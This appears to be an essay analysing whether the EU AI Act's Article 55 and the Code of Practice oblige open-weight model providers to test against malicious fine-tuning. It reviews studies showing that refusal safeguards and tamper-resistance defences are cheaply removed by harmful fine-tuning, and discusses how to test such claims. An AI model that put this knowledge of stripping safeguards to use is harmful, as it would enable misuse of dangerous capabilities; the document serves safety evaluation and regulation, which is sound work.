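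Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. These models were only slightly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data, and were more vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour. The researchers suggest that explaining a laboratory procedure requires precise facts, which appear in few documents, while being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special facts.

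If that is right, filtering will help unevenly across the four risks that the Code requires providers to assess. It looks most promising for biological and chemical weapons. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking skills without damaging defensive ones, since the two overlap heavily. Harmful manipulation probably depends even less on a distinct set of facts that could be filtered out.

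It is also uncertain whether filtering works as well in larger models. By the usual rule of thumb, training one of these models took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations (6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens), roughly 1/440 of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The researchers did not train the models as chat assistants, and they tested only factual knowledge. Larger models may be better at inferring missing facts from the data that remains after filtering. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering had little effect in the much larger gpt-oss, which suggests that the details of the filter matter a great deal. Developers rarely publish those details, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another did not.

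### What happened when other researchers tested the defences

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare models and defences under the same conditions. It includes nine attacks: two forms of harmless fine-tuning, six of harmful fine-tuning, and one attack that alters the model's internal activity while it runs. For each pairing of model and attack, software tried 40 versions of the attack and kept the most damaging one.

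StrongREJECT measures harm by scoring each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, measures usefulness. An attack counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. Without this limit, the most damaging attack on Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy from 59% to 18%.

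All 21 models reached a worst-case harm score above 0.74. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, and only two of these, TAR and CRL, did noticeably better than the undefended model. TAR also caused a large loss of ability. CRL, a refinement of circuit breaking, reduced the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious attacks stayed at 0.85.

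The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to three undefended models. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, average harm ended within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine did worst on the Llama models, where they destroyed most of the models' general ability and still left average harm at 0.70 or more.

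How effective these defences appeared depended on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues ran a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and harmful examples making up only 2% of the data, and tuned two of the defences to resist it. Booster then reduced the harm score of the attacked Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, neither defence kept the score below 0.82, whether tuned or not.

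Most of the models TamperBench tests have 8 billion parameters or fewer, although smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. TamperBench also concentrates on defences meant to preserve refusals, so it provides little evidence about filtering.

The earlier optimism arose partly because developers tested their defences in incompatible ways. Hossain and colleagues compared the papers behind four well-known defences and found that no two used the same combination of safety and usefulness measures. The attacks differed even more. O'Brien and colleagues list ten earlier papers that tried to recover dual-use biology knowledge by fine-tuning. Across those papers, the longest attack ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps, and the largest number of distinct examples ranged from 2 to 54,258.

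Small changes to a test can reverse its result. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the original evaluations of TAR and RepNoise. According to Zloczower and colleagues, changes such as a different random seed, training software, prompt format or fine-tuning dataset were enough to overturn the original conclusions. A random seed determines details such as the order in which the model sees its examples, and a real attacker would try again with another seed. Qi, Wei and colleagues cautioned against relying too heavily on such defences in their current state.

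Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when the same attack runs for longer. They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each defended model at three settings, for up to 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, and its score on the StrongREJECT scale rose by an average of 0.372. On Llama 3.1 8B at the strongest setting, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 at the end, while the undefended model scored 0.528.

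The one partial exception was a defence called VAA, which kept Zephyr's harm score at or below 0.069 throughout the attack. However, the protected model began with a general ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the unprotected one. When VAA was applied to Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose but general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker got a poor model. Each run used only one random seed, and VAA might have failed on Zephyr too if the attack had continued.

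The attacker has an advantage because the developer must choose a defence before release, while the attacker can study the released weights and then decide how long to train. Longer training by the developer does not solve this problem, because the attacker can train for longer too.

### Theoretical limits

No existing method of making a model resist training comes with a theoretical guarantee, according to Rosati and colleagues. They describe such methods as attempts to control the convergence rate, which is how quickly training reaches a given loss. For an idealised, bowl-shaped loss and the fastest method that uses only gradients, the number of steps k needed to guarantee the result is approximately:

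k ≈ √(2 C d² / r)

C is the greatest curvature of the loss, d is the distance between the released weights and the weights the attacker wants, and r is the error the attacker will tolerate. Real language models are more complex, but the formula shows what a defender can try to change. Increasing d is difficult because a pre-trained model already lies close to good solutions for most tasks, and methods designed to increase the distance have proved ineffective. Increasing C makes the loss surface steeper and forces the attacker to take smaller steps, but a hundredfold increase in curvature multiplies the number of steps by only ten.

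Rosati and colleagues designed a method that raises the curvature without changing the model's answers, and proved that it slows ordinary training. They also proved that, for a broad class of such methods including their own, an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training with a linear increase in the model's size. They conclude that stronger protection will require methods that do something other than slow training.

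The result does not show that every possible safeguard must be easy to remove. But Casper and colleagues observe that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defender can only hope to make removing them sufficiently difficult. Getting a model without the safeguard never has to cost an attacker more than training a new one, and may cost much less if another public model already lacks it. Some researchers are working on safety limits that could be verified mathematically, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of frontier models.

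### What makes a claim of tamper resistance testable

A developer who says only that a model is "tamper-resistant" has not said anything that a tester could disprove. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) proposed formal conditions for a successful defence and expressed the threat in terms of the attacker's training budget. Later experience suggests that a testable claim needs roughly this form:

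For every attack a of the stated kinds with cost(a) ≤ B: if A(a(θ₀)) ≥ A(θ₀) − ε, then H(a(θ₀)) ≤ h

In words, no attack of the stated kinds within budget B raises the harm score H above h unless it also lowers the model's general ability A by more than ε. As before, θ₀ stands for the released weights.

Tests of a safeguard have to include the kinds of attack a real attacker would try. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a defence for models in which the provider protects a small set of safety-critical weights and leaves the rest open to training. Its threat model excludes any attack that deletes, bypasses, replaces or retrains the protected part. The defence may well work under that assumption, but someone with a fully open model can change any part of it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simple attacks without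 fine-tuning could also get past two defences built to resist fine-tuning, though their success varied widely.

The budget cannot be just a number of steps, because one step may use four examples or 128 and may change the weights slightly or a lot, as the results for TAR at different settings show. A developer should also state the amount and quality of the attackers' data, the computing power they used, how many versions of the attack they tried, and how skilled they were. Skill may matter less in future. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that if an attacker has an AI model that can do the engineering, tamper resistance largely becomes a question of cost.

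The test for harm has to match the safeguard. Counting refusals suits a defence meant to preserve refusals, but if a model was trained on filtered data, testers need to check whether fine-tuning has given it the knowledge that was filtered out.

Whether a defence passes can depend on how much loss of general ability the test accepts in an attacked model. In the CTRAP experiment on Zephyr, the attack reduced the model's general ability by about 13%. At that point in the attack, the defence would have passed under a 10% limit but failed badly under a 15% limit. The developer also needs to report how much ability the defence itself removed before any attack, because a safeguard that ruins the model for ordinary users is unlikely to be adopted.

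### What a regulator could conclude from a successful defence

Suppose a provider shows that its safeguard held against several kinds of fine-tuning, up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of relevant data. A regulator could reasonably conclude that casual attackers using similar methods would probably fail, and that ordinary customers are unlikely to break the safeguard by accident. Such a result would be valuable evidence, much better than a low rate of harmful answers from the unaltered model.

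Passing a shorter test would not show that the safeguard holds at 20,000 steps, or against an attack nobody tried. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harm and general ability throughout an attack, and running the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. A regulator could then see whether harm was still rising when the test stopped. If the attack also failed on the undefended model, it was probably too weak to show anything about the defence.

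The number of attempts matters too. If a tester tries 40 attack configurations chosen at random and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tried another 40 could expect nearly three successes. Skilled testers do better than random choice, but O'Brien and colleagues also say that their own tests give only a lower bound on the worst that could happen.

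A safeguard that withstands more fine-tuning than most individuals could carry out may still not protect the public for long. Once one capable group has broken it and shared the altered model, everyone else can use that copy. The regulator therefore has to compare the fine-tuning budget used in testing with the resources of both a typical criminal and the most capable attacker likely to share an altered model.

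Tamper resistance can still be one of several reasons to think a release is safe, especially if outside researchers have tried to break the safeguards. But a provider can support a claim of tamper resistance only by maliciously fine-tuning its own model or letting someone else do so. Without such a test, a regulator has little reason, given how safeguards have fared in the past few years, to assume that a new one will withstand fine-tuning much longer than ordinary refusals do.

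## Does the text of the AI Act reach attackers who change the weights?

The AI Act does not explicitly require providers to test for fine-tuning attacks. But a court could well find that Article 55 requires such tests when a provider plans to publish a model's weights. EU courts interpret a provision by its wording, context and purpose. The wording of Article 55 can be read to include tests that change the weights, and its context and purpose support that reading. The argument for requiring these tests is stronger for fine-tuning that removes safeguards than for fine-tuning that adds capabilities.

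### The wording of the duty

Under paragraph 1(a), as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, providers must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This evaluation includes adversarial testing, with the stated aim of "identifying and mitigating systemic risks". A provider that fine-tunes a copy of its own model to see how dangerous it becomes is evaluating the model, even if a court decides that this is not adversarial testing. The meaning of that term may therefore matter less than it seems to.

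In ordinary usage, adversarial testing means attacking something to find its weaknesses, and retraining is one way to attack a model. The narrow reading has some support in Article 15, which sets cybersecurity rules for high-risk AI systems. The passage, quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), uses "adversarial examples" to mean inputs designed to make a model fail. If "adversarial" has the same sense in Article 55, testing with hostile prompts would be enough. But "adversarial example" is a fixed technical term, and the same passage covers attackers who tamper with training data or pre-trained components. Lawmakers therefore had attacks on training in mind, though they were thinking of sabotage, not of people retraining a model they had downloaded.

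The words "of the model" are harder to reconcile with the wide reading, because they most naturally refer to the model that the provider places on the market, and a retrained copy has different weights. But testers often alter a thing to learn about it, as when a carmaker crashes a car to test the design it sells. Similarly, a tester who fine-tunes a copy of a model is measuring a property of the released weights, namely how easily and how far someone can adapt them for harmful use.

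That argument weakens as the attacker contributes more. Enough data and computing power would make almost any model dangerous, and the result would then reflect the added training more than the original model. Giving other public models the same training would show how much the original model contributed.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points to Recital 111, which counts fine-tuning as well as pre-training towards a model's training compute. Under the Act, then, fine-tuning evidently does not always produce a new model. However, Recital 111 covers only work meant to improve the model before deployment, which the provider normally does, so it is weak evidence about changes that third parties make later.

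Because the duty refers to the state of the art, its content can change without an amendment. If fine-tuning tests become accepted practice for open-weight models, a provider that tests only with hostile prompts will not meet the duty. Whether developers already run such tests is a question of fact. The word "standardised" favours the narrow reading, since researchers still measure tamper resistance in incompatible ways. But Article 55(2) lets providers show compliance through a code of practice or other adequate means before any official European standard exists, so the duty can hardly depend on a particular test already being standardised.

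The aim of the testing probably matters most. If attackers can remove a model's refusals for a few dollars, a test that uses only prompts will miss an obvious way the model could do harm. So the same legal text can require more of a provider that publishes its weights than of one that keeps them private. The aim also includes mitigation, which for an open-weight model must mostly happen before release.

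### Risks that begin with the release

Paragraph 1(b) of Article 55 adds a separate duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, "including their sources", that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Publishing the weights places the model on the market, so the provider has to consider what publication makes possible. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) likewise describes Article 55 as requiring providers to deal with risks from a model's release, including the risk that release makes biological weapons easier to develop. But it mentions this only in passing, because its main subject is whether the Act's systemic-risk rules cover ESM3, a model for designing proteins. It concludes that they do not seem to.

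Paragraph 1(b) does not specify how to assess a risk, so a provider could assume that attackers will remove the model's refusals and estimate the danger from its capabilities. On its own, the paragraph supports a duty to take malicious fine-tuning into account, but not necessarily a duty to carry it out. A duty to carry it out would have to come from the testing requirement in paragraph 1(a).

The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) covers "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" that can spread at scale across the value chain (the companies and people who build on a model). Safeguard removal is foreseeable, since Hugging Face already hosts thousands of altered models. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only for AI systems and only as a kind of use. Article 3(65) refers to foreseeable effects instead, so it covers harm whether someone uses the model as released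 or changes it first.

Article 3(65) also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Safeguard removal fits this requirement well because it exposes abilities the model already had. Capability gain fits it less clearly. If an attacker's data provides most of the dangerous skill, and a much weaker model would have learned it equally well, the risk is hardly specific to advanced models. The risk probably is specific to them if only a very capable model could learn the skill from a small amount of data.

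Two recitals, both on the European Commission's site, link these provisions to the release of weights. Recital 110 states that systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle. It lists "conditions of misuse", "release and distribution strategies" and the potential to remove guardrails among the influences on those risks. It also draws attention to intentional misuse and to the ways models can make weapons easier to develop. Recital 114 states that the Act requires "the necessary model evaluations" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

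For an open-weight model, "remove" more naturally describes training the refusals away than getting round the guardrails with clever prompts, and Recital 110 lists release strategies alongside the removal of guardrails. It is plausible to read "remove" as covering only prompts when the model is hosted, because outsiders can do little else.

The broad reading then runs as follows:

1. Adversarial testing has to help identify systemic risks.
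2. For an open-weight model, those risks depend partly on how easily people can remove its safeguards and what it can do without them.
3. Prompting the released model does not reliably reveal either.
4. The provider therefore has to test versions of the model with changed weights.

The last step is the most open to challenge. A provider might have an unreleased version of the model from before refusal training, and could test that instead of attacking the finished one. If that version was otherwise equally capable, the test would show roughly which capabilities removing the safeguards would expose. It would not show what an attacker could add with further training, or whether a safeguard resists tampering, so a provider that relied on tamper resistance would still have to attack the finished model. The argument therefore supports a duty to test the model without its refusals more firmly than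 a duty to fine-tune it for harmful uses.

### What Annex XI adds

*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers must prepare. Section 2, which applies only to systemic-risk models, requires providers to describe in detail, where applicable, how they arrange internal or external adversarial testing, such as red teaming (having people act as attackers). The same item also lists "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

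This list is the only place where adversarial testing and fine-tuning appear side by side. The most natural reading treats them as separate items, which limits the list's support for the broad reading. Developers use "alignment and fine-tuning", such as refusal training, to prepare a model for release. A supporter of the narrow reading could add that lawmakers knew about fine-tuning when they wrote the list but did not describe it as a method of attack.

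That inference isn't strong either. Red teaming is only an example, and a red team with access to the weights could fine-tune them. Annex XI governs what a provider must document, not which tests it must run. Other items in the list require providers to record how they distribute the model, its licence, and how they identify its limitations, so the AI Office can see from the documentation whether a provider tested the form of access it was about to grant.

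### Can recitals and general words carry this much?

Much of the broad reading depends on Recital 110, but recitals are not legally binding. The European Court of Justice applied this rule in *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), for example. A German company had received an export refund for cheese sent to Yugoslavia. Customs officials demanded the money back because the cheese was intended for processing and, under one recital, refunds were calculated for cheese intended for direct consumption. The Court held that a recital cannot be used to depart from an act's provisions or to interpret them "in a manner clearly contrary to their wording". The exporter could therefore keep the refund if the cheese fitted one of the product codes in the binding text.

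A court can use Recital 110 to choose between two possible meanings of Article 55. The article uses the general term "adversarial testing" without listing attacks, and a test that changes the weights does not clearly contradict it. A provider could argue by analogy that a recital cannot add a fine-tuning test to Article 55, just as it could not add an exclusion to the cheese rules. But in the cheese case, the Court objected to using a recital against the binding text. Recital 110 would be much less useful if Article 55 had expressly limited testing to prompts.

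Legal certainty is a more serious concern. Companies should be able to tell what the law requires before an authority punishes them, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act's concept of systemic risk is open-ended and leaves providers to decide much of its content. A company could fairly complain if it received a large fine after following a reasonable reading of an unclear duty.

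However, that complaint applies to almost any test the Commission might demand. Article 55 does not mention prompt attacks, tests by outside experts on biological weapons, or any other specific method. If providers only had to use methods named in the text, the duty would require almost nothing. A court could also find that the duty covers malicious fine-tuning but reduce or annul the fine for a provider that had no fair warning.

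The Act is less clear about how to test for malicious fine-tuning than about whether such testing is required. Even a provider that accepts that it is required cannot tell from Article 55 whether to fine-tune for 500 steps or 10,000, or how skilled an attacker to assume. The AI Office could reduce that uncertainty by publishing what it expects.

Carey also contrasts systemic risk in the Act with systemic risk in finance, where the term usually means that failures spread between institutions that depend on each other. On Carey's reading, the Act's term also covers harm that arises from how a model interacts with society. If that is right, testing the model file in isolation would miss some of the risks the Act covers, though Carey does not discuss fine-tuning attacks.

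### Whose model is it after someone alters it?

Another argument for the narrow reading is that whoever alters a model is responsible for the result. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, the legal scholars Hacker and Holweg propose that the original provider test the base model in a generic setting with standard benchmarks, and that the company customising it test the result in the setting where it plans to use it. If the base model behaves well under standard conditions, they consider it reasonable to attribute later problems to the customisation, with exceptions such as a failure to warn about known limitations.

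They rely partly on Recital 109, which limits a provider's obligations to the modification when someone modifies or fine-tunes a model. They acknowledge that the recital is ambiguous, because it could refer only to original providers who update their own models or to anyone who fine-tunes a model. They prefer the second interpretation, partly because the original provider often will not know about other people's fine-tuning.

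Their proposal makes sense for the hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes, but works badly for a criminal, who will not test the altered model or send documentation to the AI Office. Hacker and Holweg recognise a similar gap in a hypothetical case where an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the Act bound only original providers, and the original provider had not done the fine-tuning, nobody would have to evaluate the more dangerous model. They find that result unconvincing and would close the gap by treating the organisation as a provider.

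Under the European Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the systemic-risk threshold, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, more than 50,000 times what it takes to fine-tune a 100-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. An attacker who strips a model's safeguards will therefore almost never become a provider. If the original provider has no duty to consider such attacks either, the Act requires no one to test for them.

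The argument about ownership also does not separate identifying risks before release from taking responsibility for what a stranger later does to the model. Whether a company bears that responsibility is a difficult question, but Article 55 requires it to identify foreseeable risks, and it can do so before release without accepting responsibility for every altered copy.

Hacker and Holweg support this indirectly when they discuss which models should count as general-purpose. They invoke the least-cost avoider principle from law and economics, which places a duty on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For risks that spread from one model to many users, they argue that this is usually the original developer, because one company can act at the source instead of a thousand acting downstream. This reasoning applies even more strongly when some downstream users intend to do harm.

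### How much testing would be proportionate?

Even on the broad reading, the Commission could not require unlimited adversarial testing. EU law requires the Commission's measures to be suitable for their aim, no more burdensome than any equally effective alternative, and not clearly excessive relative to their benefit. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply these conditions to the evaluations that Article 55 requires. Several of them work at the AI Office, although they wrote in a personal capacity.

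They argue that an informative evaluation has to consider how people can access a model and how it could lead to harm. They list open-source availability among the early signs of risk that can guide the choice of test. They also say that the burden on a provider should be weighed against its release strategy and how far its constraints are self-inflicted. They do not discuss malicious fine-tuning, but under these criteria a provider that chooses to publish its weights would struggle to argue that testing the consequences is an unfair burden.

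Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with tests that are easy to run, such as multiple-choice questions, and moving to more demanding ones if the results are unclear or suggest a higher risk. A model that clearly fails an easy version of a dangerous task is unlikely to succeed at the real one. With an open-weight model, this inference holds only if the tester has first stopped the model from refusing, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

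Cost is a poor reason to skip a test of safeguard removal. *Badllama 3* reported removing a smaller model's refusals for a few dollars. Even at a thousand times that price, doing the same to a systemic-risk model would cost very little compared with training it. Testing capability gain can require specialist data, expert staff and many training runs, so providers have a better proportionality argument there. A court might accept a small test for a model that performs poorly in a dangerous field, and expect a much more extensive one for a model that already performs close to expert level.

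Courts usually give the Commission some discretion over complex technical assessments, so it would probably have more freedom to decide how much fine-tuning a provider must try than to decide whether Article 55 covers fine-tuning at all, which is a question of law.

### The July 2026 amendment

EU lawmakers have since explicitly addressed technical modification in another part of the Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744, European Parliament and Council, 2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, added two bans to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. They concern AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

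Even if a provider did not intend its system to produce such material, it may not place the system on the market if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The ban could cover an image generator that produces such images after a cleverly worded prompt, but probably not one that does so only after somebody retrains it on thousands of images.

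Article 55 does not exclude modified systems from the testing duty. Supporters of the broad reading can argue that this was deliberate, since lawmakers know how to exclude such systems when they want to. The argument is reasonable, but for several reasons it does not prove much.

Lawmakers wrote Article 55 about two years before the amendment, so the amendment's wording is poor evidence of what they meant in Article 55. Without some limit, the new ban could have applied to nearly every capable open-weight image generator, because somebody could retrain almost any of them to make illegal images. Article 55 may also lack such a limit simply because a testing duty does not need one. The duty only requires a provider to identify and reduce a risk, and does not automatically prohibit the release.

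The amendment also gives the narrow reading some support. It expressly requires safeguards that take account of foreseeable misuse, and its recitals mention circumvention. A provider could argue that lawmakers say so explicitly when they want companies to plan for people who defeat safeguards. The provider could also argue that the limit reflects a general policy that providers should not be responsible for heavily modified products. However, lawmakers included the limit only in the new bans.

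It is also unclear which changes count as "significant", because the amendment's new definitions do not cover the phrase. Retraining a large model from an early stage surely qualifies. It is less clear whether attaching a small downloaded file of added weights does, since this changes the model's behaviour a great deal but takes only a few minutes and very little technical effort. If "significant" refers to effort, even the new bans might reach some altered models.

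Recital 12 of the amendment doesn't settle whether the Act covers attackers who change the weights. Under the recital, safeguards should withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", and possible measures include refusal training and data cleaning. The recital mentions open-source releases only in discussing how a provider should respond to circumvention that people have already observed or reported. A reasonable response depends partly on how the provider released the system, presumably because the provider cannot repair copies it no longer controls.

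In Chapter V, the part of the Act on general-purpose models, the amendment rewrote only Article 56(6), on how the Commission assesses codes of practice. It did not change Article 55 or the definition of systemic risk, and its recitals on the new bans and on codes do not discuss the testing duty. Lawmakers therefore neither adopted nor rejected the broad reading in 2026. The amendment mainly simplified and postponed other obligations, so lawmakers may just not have been considering Article 55.

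### Whether anyone has settled the question

As of early December 2026, no EU court appears to have ruled on what adversarial testing under Article 55 must include. The Commission has been able to fine providers for only four months, so a dispute has had little time to reach judgment.

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do not settle the question either. They mainly explain which models and companies the obligations cover, and their remark about models that another actor modifies does not specify what the original provider must test beforehand. The Commission states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They still matter in practice because the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

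Legal scholars have discussed related questions. Hacker and Holweg ask when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider, and conclude that only a judgment of the Court can clarify this. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally, which the text also does not state explicitly. He reads the Act's provisions on scope together with its definitions and recitals, including Recital 110, and argues that provisions that seem to conflict are complementary. A similar approach to Article 55 favours the broad reading, but Pistillo does not apply it to fine-tuning attacks and describes even his own question as open.

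The Code of Practice can show what the Commission accepts as compliance, but it cannot settle what the Act means. In Recital 41 of the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council say such codes have "limited legal effect" and that following one does not create a legal presumption of compliance. A provider that has not signed the Code could therefore dispute the meaning of Article 55, even if the Code clearly required signatories to test for malicious fine-tuning.

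## What does the Code of Practice ask of its signatories?

The Code comes closer than the Act to requiring malicious fine-tuning. It twice names fine-tuning attacks as an example of what safeguards should withstand, and it requires signatories to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. A signatory that publishes weights will therefore struggle to complete its evaluation without some fine-tuning of its own. How much fine-tuning it needs depends on its reasons for thinking the release is safe.

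### The decision before release

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a process that signatories must complete before placing a model on the market. A signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them with evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable (the acceptance determination). If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and repeat the process.

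Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set measurable risk tiers for each of the four risks that they must all assess. They define these tiers mainly by what a model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond what their own model has reached. For example, a tier for biological weapons might begin where a model gives a novice substantial practical help. Signatories choose their own tiers but must justify them to the AI Office.

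The determination must also include a safety margin, which has to allow for three kinds of uncertainty:

- The sources of risk may change, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The evaluations may have understated what the model can do.
- People may circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards.

All three matter for malicious fine-tuning. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but does not specify how wide it should be.

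If the risks are unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. A provider cannot recall published weights, so it must rely almost entirely on the decision it makes before release.

### Safeguards that withstand attack

Under Measure 5.1, signatories must consider how they release and distribute a model, and the model's safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The measure gives "fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking" (using prompts to get past a safeguard) as examples of such pressure.

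A signatory might argue that the word "or" lets it choose which of the two attacks its safeguards must withstand. This argument is plausible for a model that stays on the provider's computers if the provider offers no fine-tuning service. It is much less plausible for an open-weight model, because an attacker who cannot get past the refusals with prompts can remove them by fine-tuning the model for a few dollars.

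Measure 5.1 also lists examples of safeguards. Some, such as monitoring and output filters, offer little protection once the weights are public. Another is staged access, such as keeping the weights private at first. A provider could learn during that period how people misuse the hosted model, but it would learn little about what they could do by retraining it.

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to evaluate how well their safeguards work, including under adversarial pressure, for which it gives the same two examples. They must use at least state-of-the-art techniques and consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone can get round them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The more the acceptance determination relies on particular safeguards, the broader and deeper this testing must be. A signatory that relies heavily on refusals must therefore attack them much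 more thoroughly than one that does not rely on them.

### Matching what attackers can bring out

Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, applies even if a signatory does not rely on safeguards. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques, which may include fine-tuning and prompt engineering, to reduce the risk of understating the model's abilities. They must also at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario".

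This is probably the Code's strongest support for a fine-tuning test. Suppose the scenario involves a small group with some biology training and enough money to rent GPUs. If the model is available only as a hosted service, the group can write prompts and perhaps use a fine-tuning service that the provider monitors. If the weights are public, the group can fine-tune the model privately, so the signatory's testers must be able to fine-tune it at least as well as the group could.

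The appendix clearly covers fine-tuning that stops a model from refusing or brings out knowledge it already has. It is less clear whether it covers fine-tuning that gives a model new capabilities. The Code's definition of elicitation includes technical work "to systematically enhance a model's capabilities" in order to measure the full range that "can likely be attained". If a day's training on public material gives a model a harmful skill, an attacker can likely attain that skill. But technical writers usually use "elicitation" for bringing out what a model can already do, and the appendix refers to attackers' elicitation capabilities, not to their ability to teach a model new skills.

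The appendix is probably best read as covering modest fine-tuning on material a likely attacker could obtain, but not extensive new training. Testers often cannot tell whether fine-tuning has added a capability or revealed one the model already had. A tester who must minimise the risk of under-elicitation can therefore hardly leave out a short training run just because it might add some capability.

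A signatory also has some control over which attackers it considers, because it writes the risk scenarios itself and Measure 2.2 requires only that they be appropriate. It could write scenarios in which nobody fine-tunes the model, but it would struggle to defend them for an open-weight release when thousands of altered models are already in circulation.

Appendix 3.4 requires that testers have adequate computing power, staff and access to the model for this work. Where appropriate, that access includes gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards. Engineers should also check whether refusals have artificially lowered the model's scores. According to Samwald and colleagues, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Independent external evaluators must normally test the model too, with comparable access and resources.

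### Which versions count as "the model"

The Act leaves it unclear whether "the model" means only the released file, but the Code's glossary largely resolves this for signatories. In risk assessment, "model" generally refers to all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, variants of them with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A signatory therefore cannot evaluate only the version that refuses harmful requests.

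The glossary does not specify who must have made a version. This hardly matters for safeguard removal, because a provider's own version without refusals is a reasonable substitute for one whose safeguards a third party has removed. It matters more for capability gain, because the glossary's examples, which are not exhaustive, do not include a version that someone has trained on dangerous biology. The Act's definitions also prevail over the glossary if the two conflict, so the glossary cannot expand the duty in Article 55.

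Appendix 1.3.3 lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a potential source of systemic risk, along with release strategies and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. Signatories use this list to identify risks, but it does not itself require any test. Its main effect may be indirect, through the safety margin, which must allow for uncertainty about the sources of risk.

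### How binding the wording is

No provision of the Code states that every provider of an open-weight model must fine-tune it maliciously. The Code mentions fine-tuning attacks and fine-tuning as a means of elicitation only as examples, introduced by "e.g." and "such as" respectively. Measure 3.2 likewise lists red-teaming and other adversarial testing as examples of evaluation methods, alongside question sets, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. A signatory that used only question sets might satisfy that list but would not satisfy Article 55, which expressly requires adversarial testing.

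The duties that these examples illustrate are more binding than the examples. The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be appropriate, "including" sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, so robustness is compulsory even though the kind of attack named is only an example. Testing under adversarial pressure is compulsory under Appendix 3.3 for the same reason. Signatories must also match misuse actors wherever a scenario involves them.

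The Code also requires state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", so a signatory cannot justify a weak test by showing that its competitors use it too. A simple biology test might be enough to rule out the risk if the model fails it even after its refusals have been removed, but not if the model is still refusing to answer.

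Words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" leave a lot to judgement. A signatory that skipped fine-tuning for a capable open-weight model would probably breach the Code. If the signatory ran a small fine-tuning test and documented it carefully, the AI Office would have to show that the test was too weak, and the Code doesn't specify how many training steps or how much data a test should use.

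### Two routes to an open-weight release

A provider planning to publish the weights of a systemic-risk model might measure dangerous biological capability on a 100-point test and decide that the risk becomes unacceptable at 50. With a 10-point safety margin, it would accept a score of up to 40. The model as released might score 5 because it refuses nearly every question.

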